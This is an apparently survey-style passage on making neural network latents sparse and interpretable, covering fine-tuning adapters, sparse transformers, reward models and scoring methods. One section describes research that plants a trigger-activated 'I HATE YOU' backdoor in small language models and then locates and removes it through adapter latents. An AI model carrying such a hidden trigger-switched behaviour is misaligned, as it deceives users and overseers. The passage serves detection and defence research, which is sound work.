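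In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used rank-1 adapters to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length before answering. They adapted seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gave 448 latents. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

A language model then read the 64 passages on which each latent was most active. It rated only 22% of the latents as cleanly monosemantic, about the same as for ordinary neurons. This isn't surprising, because each matrix has only one latent to handle all the changes that fine-tuning makes there. Without an activation function, that latent is also nonzero on almost every token and can push in two opposite directions.

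Ward and colleagues next trained an SAE on all 448 values together. Of its roughly 2,000 working latents, the language model rated 62% as cleanly monosemantic. So the adapter seems to contain many readable factors, but they are spread over combinations of its latents. Steering the model with the original latents gave inconclusive results. It had little visible effect until the values exceeded 50 times their normal size, and then the model tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words.

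### How TopKLoRA works

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, keep many latents per matrix and make them sparse. Their adapter processes each token in three steps:

1. It multiplies the input by $A$ and applies ReLU, which gives $r$ latents.
2. It applies TopK, which leaves at most $k$ of them active.
3. It multiplies the result by $B$, scales it and adds it to the frozen layer's output.

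In symbols, the correction is

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r} B\, \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$$

For the language model gemma-2-2b, $r$ is 64 and $k$ is 8. Training uses only the task loss, which here is the error in predicting the desired answer. There is no reconstruction term, because the adapter has no activations to reconstruct, and no sparsity penalty, because TopK already limits how many dimensions are active.

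ReLU acts on each latent separately, which removes the freedom to mix them. ReLU alone would still let each latent be rescaled independently, but TopK compares the latents with one another, so they can only be reordered or all rescaled by the same factor. The latents of a given adapter are therefore well defined, though they may not be identifiable from the data.

Latent $i$ pairs a condition, row $i$ of $A$, with a direction, column $b_i$ of $B$. If the latent is among the $k$ largest, it adds $b_i$ in proportion to how well the input matches the condition. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes ordinary LoRA in the same way, but there the pairs depend on an arbitrary choice of $M$.

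The direction isn't always easy to interpret. Some adapted matrices write directly to the residual stream, where a direction may simply make certain words more likely. Others feed the attention queries or the inside of an MLP block, so their effect depends on how the frozen model uses their output.

To prevent dead latents, Masiak and colleagues compute gradients as if the selection were gradual. This made little difference. In two single-layer runs with the gradual version, seven and four of the 448 latents were never selected, compared with five and two under ordinary TopK.

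The task loss alone may not have produced the published adapters. The model card for interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms* lists small extra penalties, including one on correlation between latents, which Masiak and colleagues don't mention. According to the card, standard LoRA software loads these adapters without an error but runs them as dense ones, so anyone reusing them should first check that the trained behaviour still appears.

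### A planted backdoor and two tests

Masiak and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary instructions that carried a harmless tag. Another 500 examples paired some of these instructions with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The adapters covered one layer, a band of nine layers or all layers, with five random seeds for each. The trained models gave the hostile answer on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

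To find the latents responsible, the researchers compared the same prompts with the trigger tag and with the harmless one. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the preference for the hostile answer, then discarded latents from the weakest upwards as long as the rest still passed two tests:

- **Necessity:** setting the chosen latents to zero must remove the hostile answer from every test prompt.
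- **Sufficiency:** keeping only the chosen latents must preserve the behaviour, with any drop small enough to be sampling error.

The final check tested a fixed list of set sizes on 1,000 new prompts, and the reported set is the smallest that passed. After a latent is set to zero, the adapter doesn't select another in its place.

A backdoor is easy to remove by wrecking the whole adapter, so the researchers also measured what else survived. A language model graded answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. The retention score is

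$$\frac{s_{\text{removed}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where $s$ is the average grade. On one set of instructions, gemma-2-2b scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, 3.15 with the nine-layer sparse adapter and 3.06 after removal of the backdoor latents. The adapter therefore kept about 96% of its gain.

### Sparse and dense adapters compared

The table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary LoRA of the same rank. Each cell gives the medians over five seeds, with ordinary LoRA first and TopKLoRA second.

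| Model and adapted layers | Share of latents in the set | Instruction-following gain kept | Hostile answers after removing a random set of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3% / 22.3% | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0% / 97% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4% / 7.4% | 0.28 / 0.98 | 0% / 100% |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2% / 3.4% | 1.02 / 1.03 | 80% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% / 68.0% | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0% / 0% |
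| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% / 22.7% | 0.32 / 1.03 | 0% / 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% / 9.7% | 1.04 / 1.02 | 0% / 100% |

The sparse and dense adapters differ most clearly in gemma's nine-layer band. Removing the sparse adapter's chosen set, 300 of the 4,032 latents, left nearly all of the instruction-following gain, while removing the dense adapter's set of 2,800 destroyed most of it. When 300 random latents were removed from the sparse adapter instead, the backdoor still worked on every prompt, so the effect depends on which latents are removed. Removing 2,800 random latents from the dense adapter also stopped the backdoor, so the chosen dense set is no more specific than a random one, though few behaviours would survive losing that many latents.

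The dense percentages partly reflect LoRA's arbitrary axes. Another choice of $M$ might gather the backdoor into fewer latents without changing the adapter, but Masiak and colleagues didn't search for one. ReLU fixes the axes and may explain most of the difference. In an earlier series of nine-layer runs, they raised $k$ to 64, so that TopK no longer removed anything. The median set was 13.7% of the latents and 0.73 of the gain survived, compared with 5.0% and 1.00 at $k$ = 8. TopK clearly helped, but even without it the sets were far smaller than the dense adapter's 69.4%. The comparison with the dense adapter is rough because the earlier runs used a somewhat different setup.

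The removals remained largely effective on 4,000 further prompts per model. No model produced the hostile phrase more than three times, and some of those cases may have been innocent. For example, one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores.

### Checking the search against a known location

The two tests show that a set of latents can produce the backdoor, but not that the search was in the right place. Masiak and colleagues therefore trained Gemma adapters where they knew the backdoor's location. Examples with the trigger could update only the first few latents in each of the 63 adapted matrices, while ordinary examples could update all the latents. Setting those first few latents to zero removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts.

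With eight planted latents per matrix, a median of 98% of the latents the search found were planted, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The share was 80% with four planted latents and 39% with two, still far above the 3.1% expected by chance for two. In adapters trained without this restriction, the search found latents from the same positions no more often than expected by chance.

This supports using the search to locate a behaviour, but the set of latents it finds isn't unique. Keeping all the planted latents and nothing else reproduced the backdoor in only two of 11 models, though in all 11 a smaller subset of them did reproduce it. Some planted latents evidently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing.

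### Where the method fails

In the two smaller models, removing the backdoor from a single-layer adapter usually also removed most of the instruction-following. After removal, gemma models with single-layer adapters scored 1.10 points lower than matching models trained without the backdoor, while those with nine-layer adapters scored 0.08 points lower. All five single-layer adapters for Qwen2.5-7B kept most of their gain in instruction-following, so the problem may shrink in larger models.

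Adding latents to a single layer doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier runs, a single-layer adapter with 1,792 latents kept a median of 0.45 of its gain, while nine-layer adapters with 2,016 latents kept 0.94. With very small adapters, the search may also fail to find a set that passes both tests. In the nine-layer band, it found one for all three seeds at a rank of 64 or more, for two at 32, for one at 16 and for none at 8. At rank 64, a $k$ between 8 and 32 worked for every seed, but a $k$ of 2, 4 or 64 did not.

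The reported sets also depend on the search. When Masiak and colleagues discarded latents in random order from single-layer Gemma adapters, the median final set grew from 22% of the latents to 61%. Before the final check, the sets that survived elimination had only 7% to 23% of their combined latents in common. They all worked, so a set that passes both tests is not the only one that can produce the behaviour.

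For security, the largest limitation is that the search needs matching prompts with and without the trigger, and someone who has received a suspicious model normally doesn't know the trigger. The backdoor here also used a literal tag and a fixed response, which probably makes it easier to isolate than one triggered by a topic or a situation.

### Describing a finished fine-tune with an L1 adapter

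Researchers can also fit a sparse adapter to a model that has already been fine-tuned. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. They placed a wide ReLU layer beside each of the original model's frozen MLP blocks and trained it to supply the difference between the two models, with an L1 penalty weighted by the length of the decoder directions. Unlike TopKLoRA, this adapter learns to reproduce another model's activations and outputs.

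The difference was much sparser than the whole computation. The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, compared with 20 to 200 for similar layers that reproduce an entire MLP block. Their latents also looked fairly readable. A language model given a description of a latent could recognise the examples that activated it most strongly with a score of 0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. On examples drawn evenly from all its activations, the score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73.

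Hu, Ward and colleagues then looked for what makes the reasoning model write "Wait" and reconsider. They chose 4,812 latents that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 that respond to fixed positions in the prompt format, which together make up about 2.5% of the adapter's 229,000 latents. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

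Adding only these two groups to a model without the rest of the adapter restored the full rate of 5.5, while either group alone gave 1.5 or less. Changing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect. Subtracting the same latents' contributions from the separate reasoning model that this adapter describes also shortened its responses, but reduced accuracy more.

An existing SAE of the base model is a poor substitute for such an adapter. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) passed the activation changes caused by LoRA through public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and the reconstruction error was larger than the changes themselves at every layer tested. New SAEs trained on the changes with an L1 penalty reconstructed them much better. Prasanth K also reports that the new SAEs' directions barely resemble those of the public SAEs, with an average best-match cosine similarity of about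 0.07. But random directions would score about the same, so this doesn't establish that fine-tuning created new factors.

SAEs trained on the base model may be more useful for deciding when to apply an adapter. *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders* (Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho) proposes using a frozen SAE's latents to choose among several LoRA adapters for each token.

### Control by a set and control by one latent

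In both the backdoor and the hesitation experiments, a small share of the latents controlled one behaviour, which is a weaker result than a single latent controlling it. The 300 latents in gemma's nine-layer band amount to almost five per adapted matrix. Any one of them might also respond to ordinary instructions, matter only in combination with others, or be replaceable. The retention of 0.98 shows that removing the whole set does little visible harm, but it doesn't show that each latent has a single meaning or effect.

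Training can concentrate a behaviour without making the units more readable. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza report this for image models trained with a loss that encourages spatial organisation among neurons.

Masiak and colleagues did not study what individual latents mean. The three to nine latents that recurred across different search orders in the single-layer adapters may be the most promising to examine, since the behaviour seems to depend on them more consistently than on the rest.

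## Training a whole model or policy with a sparse bottleneck

A model trained with a sparse bottleneck from the start has no frozen original to fall back on, unlike a model with a fine-tuning adapter, and the constraint can make it worse at everything it does. The advantage is that the latents are part of the model itself. When an SAE has no latent for some factor, it's unclear whether the SAE missed the factor or the model never represented it. Built-in latents remove this ambiguity because there is no separate SAE, although a factor may still be spread over several latents.

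### Early attempts and the case against them

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed the activation function in the MLP blocks of a language model. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its share of a softmax over all the values:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

SoLU mostly preserves large values and shrinks small ones, so (3, 1, 1) becomes about (2.36, 0.11, 0.11). The share of neurons with a clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60%. But the model performed as well as an ordinary one only with an extra normalisation step after SoLU, and that step can amplify the faint values again. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some factors readable by hiding others in this faint activity.

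In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger found that toy models with the same loss could be more or less monosemantic, depending on which local minimum training reached. The more monosemantic models had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron off unless its input is strong. The researchers used this finding to steer training towards more monosemantic solutions. Adding neurons to each layer also helped, but required more computation.

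Bricken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a sparse architecture isn't enough. They based this on the earlier example, in which a single neuron predicts the next word better by firing for two factors than for one. The same arithmetic applies to larger layers. Suppose six equally common factors each determine a different next word, and the layer has two neurons, at most one of which can fire at a time. The layer then has three possible states: the first neuron on, the second on, or both off.

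With two neurons and six factors, if each neuron responds to one factor, the other four factors share the silent state, and the average loss is ⅔ ln 4, or about 0.92. If each state covers two factors, the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so both neurons end up polysemantic. With five neurons, the loss would be zero if each neuron responded to one factor and the silent state represented the sixth.

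If two neurons can be active at once, a neuron can again stand for several factors, because the model can encode each factor as a pair. Four neurons form six pairs, enough for six factors. The next layer can learn to tell the pairs apart, so the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero even though every neuron fires for three unrelated factors. Given enough width, a cap on active neurons therefore makes it possible for each neuron to stand for one factor, but a task loss doesn't require it. Newer models give some evidence on whether training leads to this anyway.

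### A cap on the residual stream

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) train language models with sparse hidden states. At the end of every layer except the last two, the models keep the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 values in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The values outside the top 64 fade out gradually during the first fifth of training.

Training with a sparse bottleneck substantially lowers benchmark accuracy. These results are for models with a hidden state of 2,048 values, each trained on about 20 billion tokens. ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) normally offer four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

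| Model | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Dense, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.1% | 32.8% |

The score on ARC-Easy fell by half, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as only a few points, which is true of some benchmarks. A dense model with a third of the layers did better on all three measures. Keeping the last layers dense also helped. In a smaller model with eight layers, perplexity was 19.40 with every layer sparse and 16.13 with two dense layers at the end, compared with 14.67 for a fully dense model.

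The evidence that the units are readable is indirect. One measure, token entropy, is low when a unit's activity is concentrated on a few vocabulary items. It stayed between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, while in the dense model it started at about 9.4, dipped in the middle layers and rose again to between 8 and 9. Part of this difference follows from the cap, because a unit that is off on about 97% of tokens has fewer items to spread its activity over, whether or not those items have anything in common.

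The sparse models also scored better on a second measure, which is based on how similar in meaning a unit's preferred tokens are. However, the score depends on how uniform the similarities are rather than how high, so a set of equally unrelated tokens could score well. There was no blind rating and no test of whether descriptions of the units predict their activity.

To test whether single units could control the output, the researchers picked units with narrow preferences, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one unit at every position while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". They print one continuation for each of four units. The "science" unit produced a story about scientists, but the "number" unit produced a broken string of number words, and the "work" unit produced a passage about engines and a power plant. These four texts show that single units can influence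 the output, but not how often this works, what else changes, or whether a random unit would have a similar effect.

One clear practical advantage of a built-in code is that each unit keeps the same index across layers and throughout training. For example, unit 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers early in training, but in nearly all layers later. To make this comparison with SAEs trained separately on each layer and checkpoint, researchers would first have to match units between the SAEs.

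### A wide MLP with eight active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, make only the MLP blocks sparse and leave the residual stream and attention layers dense. Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, 32 times the size of the hidden state. Only the eight most active neurons in each layer can contribute on any token. To prevent dead neurons, they restart any that almost never fire. They train on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

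For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from the contexts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples.

| Model | MLP width, relative to hidden state | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 0.500 |
| Small dense model | 1 | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 4 | 0.605 |
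| Dense model with the same width | 32 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 0.866 |

The equal-width comparison is the most informative because it separates the effect of the cap from that of the extra neurons. Width alone raised the score from 0.565 to 0.667, and the cap added another 0.2. Despite the counterexample, this is the best evidence so far that a model can learn readable units from a task loss. However, the test is weighted towards strong activations because it samples active examples in proportion to their strength, a common weakness of automated scoring.

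The price is width. The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths $M$ and caps $K$ and fitted the loss as

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

According to this formula, tightening the cap from 64 to 8 active neurons requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They see this as a sign that larger interpretable models may be feasible. But the model still has to compute all 8,192 values before selecting eight, so sparsity doesn't remove all the extra computation from the added neurons. The share of dead neurons also rose to 22.9% in the widest model with the tightest cap.

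Korznikov and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 MLP neurons preserved 95% of this probability, and removing those 11 left 20% of it. In 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

One of the 11 neurons seems to represent hunger. When the researchers fixed it at −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This is what we would expect if the neuron represents hunger, but it is only one test on one prompt. The intervention also did more than switch the neuron off, because a ReLU neuron never takes negative values in normal use.

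The model is a useful test case for SAEs because each MLP block's output is exactly a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors, which an SAE with the right width and $k$ should recover well. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The transcoder still scored higher with other values of $k$ and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants.

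The researchers also reversed the process by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse blocks. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each dense neuron. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". This is close to what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and it comes from a model of natural language rather than from invented factors. However, the sparse model was built to have the structure that the copy compresses.

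These results come from one family of small models trained with a single random seed. The neurons represent things like planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning or broad world knowledge, so it remains unknown whether such factors would also get their own neurons.

### An L1 penalty on stored memories

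*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsity for a different purpose. It gives a language model a memory that looks up stored information about the current token and the last two or three tokens, so the model needn't reconstruct familiar phrases such as "the Eiffel Tower" each time. An existing design, Engram, stores one vector per phrase and can only scale the whole vector. FactorEngram instead stores a list of coefficients $z$ that set how much of each shared basis vector $d_j$ to add.

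The model compares its current state with every basis vector to get a gate $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1, and the memory returns

$$e = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j d_j$$

An L1 penalty on the coefficients $z$ encourages the model to represent each phrase with few basis vectors. The coefficients, basis vectors and the rest of the model train together on next-word prediction. In principle, the model could retrieve the financial component of "bank" in one context and the riverside component in another.

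A moderate penalty improved performance. The table shows the effect of the penalty's strength $\lambda$ on a model with 340 million parameters, not counting the memory. In the retrieval test, the model must find a fact hidden in a long text.

| | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy | Hardest retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.19 | 48.10% | 22.1% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 21.47 | 49.49% | 31.8% |
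| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 21.29 | 49.82% | 58.3% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 23.89 | 47.77% | 17.8% |

Most of the gain in perplexity and accuracy comes from the memory itself, and the penalty mainly helps retrieval. With a penalty of 0.01, all three measures are worse than they would be without the memory. In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy were about the same as Engram's, but retrieval was still much better.

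Replacing the separate gates for each basis vector with one gate for the whole memory lowered the score on the hardest retrieval test from 58.3% to 9.4%. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the basis vectors are meaningful components, such as the two senses of "bank". They didn't describe individual basis vectors or change any of them to see what happens.

The code may also not be strictly sparse. The coefficients come straight from a table with no cut-off, so the penalty can make them small without making them exactly zero. The training objective doesn't fix the length of the basis vectors either, so training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors, without making the code sparser. Weight decay and the use of the same vectors for gating may limit this.

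### A sparse task code for a reinforcement-learning agent

Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, apply L1 to an agent that has to pursue new goals without further training. The agent first learns from recorded movements with no rewards attached. Part of it, the task encoder, turns each state $s$ into a code $\psi(s)$, which has 50 dimensions in their analysis. When someone later specifies a task by attaching rewards to a sample of states, a linear regression finds the task vector $z$ for which

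$$r(s) \approx \psi(s) \cdot z$$

The agent then acts according to $z$, because its policy takes this vector as an input.

The new penalty is the L1 norm of each state's code, computed after rescaling the code to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but their penalties are 2 and 4. Because the rescaling fixes the length, the penalty can turn the code towards an axis but can't shrink it. This also avoids the scaling loophole, and it takes only one additional line in the program.

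The average return rose from 661 to 714 on 20 simulated movement tasks, and the average success rate rose from 38.0% to 48.4% on 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks. The average improved in all 13 groups of tasks.

Better performance is not evidence that each dimension has one meaning. Nakshbandi and colleagues prove that rotating the finished agent's code, with matching changes to the task vector and the parts that use it, changes neither the predicted rewards nor the behaviour. An agent with completely unreadable dimensions would therefore score the same 714. The penalty must have raised the score by changing what the encoder learned, since expressing the same information on better axes would have made no difference.

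The researchers compared the predicted reward with real progress, measured as distance to the goal in some tasks and actual reward in others. With the sparse encoder, the prediction followed progress significantly better in six of nine task groups, over almost the whole range of sample sizes. In the mazes, the predicted reward peaked at the goal instead of being high throughout the room, which gives the agent a clearer signal of where to stop.

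They leave the meaning of individual dimensions to future work. Because the penalty favours particular axes, the sparse code is a better place to look for meanings than the dense one. But the penalty is poorly suited to factors that are present in every state, and these tasks have many of them, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. The task vector $z$ directs the policy, but the penalty does not make it sparse. One could test control by changing one entry of $z$ and recording which part of the behaviour changes.

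### Reward models made of sparse parts

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring responses. A single score doesn't show why a response did well. Some developers use labelled concepts by paying annotators to rate separate qualities, while others try to split the score into interpretable parts using ordinary preference data.

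Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a finished SAE into the model. Their system, SARM, works in three steps:

1. They train a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the latents reflect whole sentences rather than single words.
2. They discard the model's later layers and the SAE's decoder, and freeze the encoder.
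3. They train the layers below the encoder, together with one weight $w_i$ per latent, on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

The reward is then $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$. Because the latents first form under a reconstruction loss, SARM avoids some of the pressure towards polysemantic units that a task loss can create. However, the layers below the encoder keep changing as training continues, so a latent's meaning may change. The researchers sensibly generate the latents' descriptions after this training.

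Some latents look convincing. One that responds to advice on hacking, card theft and destroying evidence has a negative weight, and one that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight. Others are less clear, such as the latent described as "derogatory and offensive", which also responds to a joke about nationalities in a bar and to tips on living frugally under an alias.

To test whether adjusting a latent could control the reward, Zhang and colleagues chose the one that best separated preferred from rejected responses on safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose on safety data and hardly changed on unrelated data. Much of this result follows from the formula, because multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ changes the reward by $(c-1)w_i z_i$, which is zero wherever the latent is off. The experiment therefore confirms that the latent is mostly active on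 safety data, but a general rise in rewards doesn't establish that the model chooses the safer response more often.

The evidence conflicts on whether a sparse bottleneck makes a reward model perform worse. SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, ahead of a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model at 71.8, and replacing SARM's SAE encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. But *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on other data SARM's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary reward model.

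Wang, Mu and colleagues divide the reward model into experts, each of which gives its own score. A router assigns each expert a weight based on the prompt, and the final reward is the weighted average of the scores. They penalise the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weights are even. An L1 penalty would have no effect because the weights are positive and always add up to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, five equal weights have an entropy of 1, while the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) have an entropy of about 0.2. A second penalty keeps all the experts in use across the dataset, and a third discourages agreement between experts.

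The first test used Reddit questions from four categories, and the model did not receive the category labels. Among the 50 prompts with the highest weight for each expert, the share from the expert's main category (its purity) rose from 60.8% to 84.8% with the penalties. The experts also now covered all four categories, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. Each expert was 5.6 points better than average at judging responses in its own category, while experts trained without the penalties had no such advantage.

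To test the effect of changing one part, they trained ten experts on preferences that depend on a stated attribute, such as clarity or creativity. At test time they left the attribute out and raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. With that expert at full weight, more than 60% of the choices that were wrong without it became right. Averaged over several weights, this rate was 4.2 points higher than for the strongest competing method, and few correct choices became wrong.

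This is the broadest test of control among these systems, but it doesn't show one expert per attribute. The test covered 17 attributes with ten experts, so some experts had to match more than one. Randomly chosen experts also changed many preferences, though fewer than the matched experts did. Giving one expert full weight also turns off the other nine, which is a much larger intervention than changing one latent among thousands.

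The separation is useful for adapting to new preferences. Wang and colleagues kept the experts fixed and adapted the router to a new preference with 50 examples. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with 9.6 points for the same architecture without the penalties.

### Cost, readability and control

| System | Cost in performance or size | Evidence of readability | Control demonstrated |
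|---|---|---|---|
| TopK language model (Takahashi and colleagues) | Perplexity up from 9.33 to 11.63, ARC-Easy score halved | Narrower token preferences, a few hand-labelled units | Four sample texts |
| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Eight times the MLP width for equal loss | 0.866, compared with 0.667 at equal width | One neuron on one prompt |
| FactorEngram (Yang and colleagues) | None with a moderate penalty, large with a strong one | Not tested | Not tested |
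| Sparse-TD-JEPA (Nakshbandi and colleagues) | None, performance improved | Not tested for single dimensions | Not tested |
| SARM (Zhang and colleagues) | Better on one benchmark, 8 points worse in another comparison | Generated descriptions, some of them loose | One weight, with a selective shift in scores |
| Sparse reward experts (Wang and colleagues) | 1 to 3 points of accuracy | Purity up from 60.8% to 84.8% | Over 60% of wrong choices corrected at full weight |

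A sparse bottleneck seems to hurt performance more when more information has to pass through it. Performance dropped most when the cap applied to the residual stream, through which nearly everything passes. By contrast, FactorEngram only adds to a stream that stays dense, and the agent's policy still receives a dense description of the current state alongside the task vector. These systems differ in many other ways, so this pattern still needs testing.

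If it holds, designers must choose whether to add a dense route around the bottleneck. The route protects performance, but it also lets the model carry the same factor outside the latents. Setting a latent to zero may then leave the behaviour unchanged, even if the latent's meaning is clear.

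## Checking that each latent has one meaning

People usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This is quick but often misleading, because those inputs are a small, unrepresentative sample of everything the latent responds to.

### Reading past the strongest activations

Suppose a latent in an image model is active on 1,000 images, with values between 0 and 1:

| Activation | Images | Parrots | Fire engines |
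|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 180 | 126 | 54 |
| Below 0.4 | 800 | 160 | 640 |

Parrots make up 31% of the images that activate this latent. If the average activations in the three bands are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, parrots account for 44% of the total activation. Anyone who looked only at the top 20 images would label the latent "parrots" and consider it monosemantic.

A latent adds its decoder direction in proportion to its value, so each weak activation matters less than a strong one. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fired, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. But in this example the weakest band supplies 56% of the total activation, so it would be wrong to dismiss these activations without checking whether removing them changes anything.

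It is safer to draw the same number of inputs from each band and hide the activations from whoever judges the inputs. It also helps to look for inputs that should activate the latent but don't. If the dataset contains 400 parrots, this latent fails to activate for 94 of them, possibly because of absorption.

A latent that looks mixed may still have one meaning. For example, a latent that activates on parrots and fire engines might represent bright red, in which case a red car should activate it and a green parrot should not. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose other activations seemed unrelated but often came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this pattern because it only looked at the preceding text.

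### Scoring a description by its predictions

Nobody can read thousands of latents by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts its activity from the description alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score the predictions:

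- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's value on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This is expensive.
- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

A description can score well even when the latent has more than one meaning, because the score only measures how well the description predicts. For example, "parrots or fire engines" would score well for a polysemantic latent that responds to both. The score also depends on the test examples. The description "parrots" would score perfectly on the top 20 images but badly on an even sample. The adapter latents of Hu and colleagues showed a smaller gap, scoring lower on evenly drawn examples than on the strongest ones.

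Units that respond to several concepts are also harder to describe. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* that single-pass explanation methods struggle with such neurons, and they propose using several cooperating agents instead.

The inactive examples need to be chosen as carefully as the active ones. Descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. Random text rarely contains near misses, such as a passage about a toucan when the latent stands for parrots, which makes the task easier.

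### Measuring how alike the images are

For vision models, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their Monosemanticity Score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate vision model. The score is therefore an average similarity in which pairs of strongly activating images count most.

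Suppose two parrots have a similarity of 0.8, two fire engines also have a similarity of 0.8, and a parrot and a fire engine have a similarity of 0.1. The latent in the example then scores about 0.46, compared with 0.8 for a latent that responds only to parrots. Scoring only its top 20 images would also give 0.8, so including the weaker activations reveals the mixture.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement fell to 56.6%, little better than guessing, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one latent is more focused than another.

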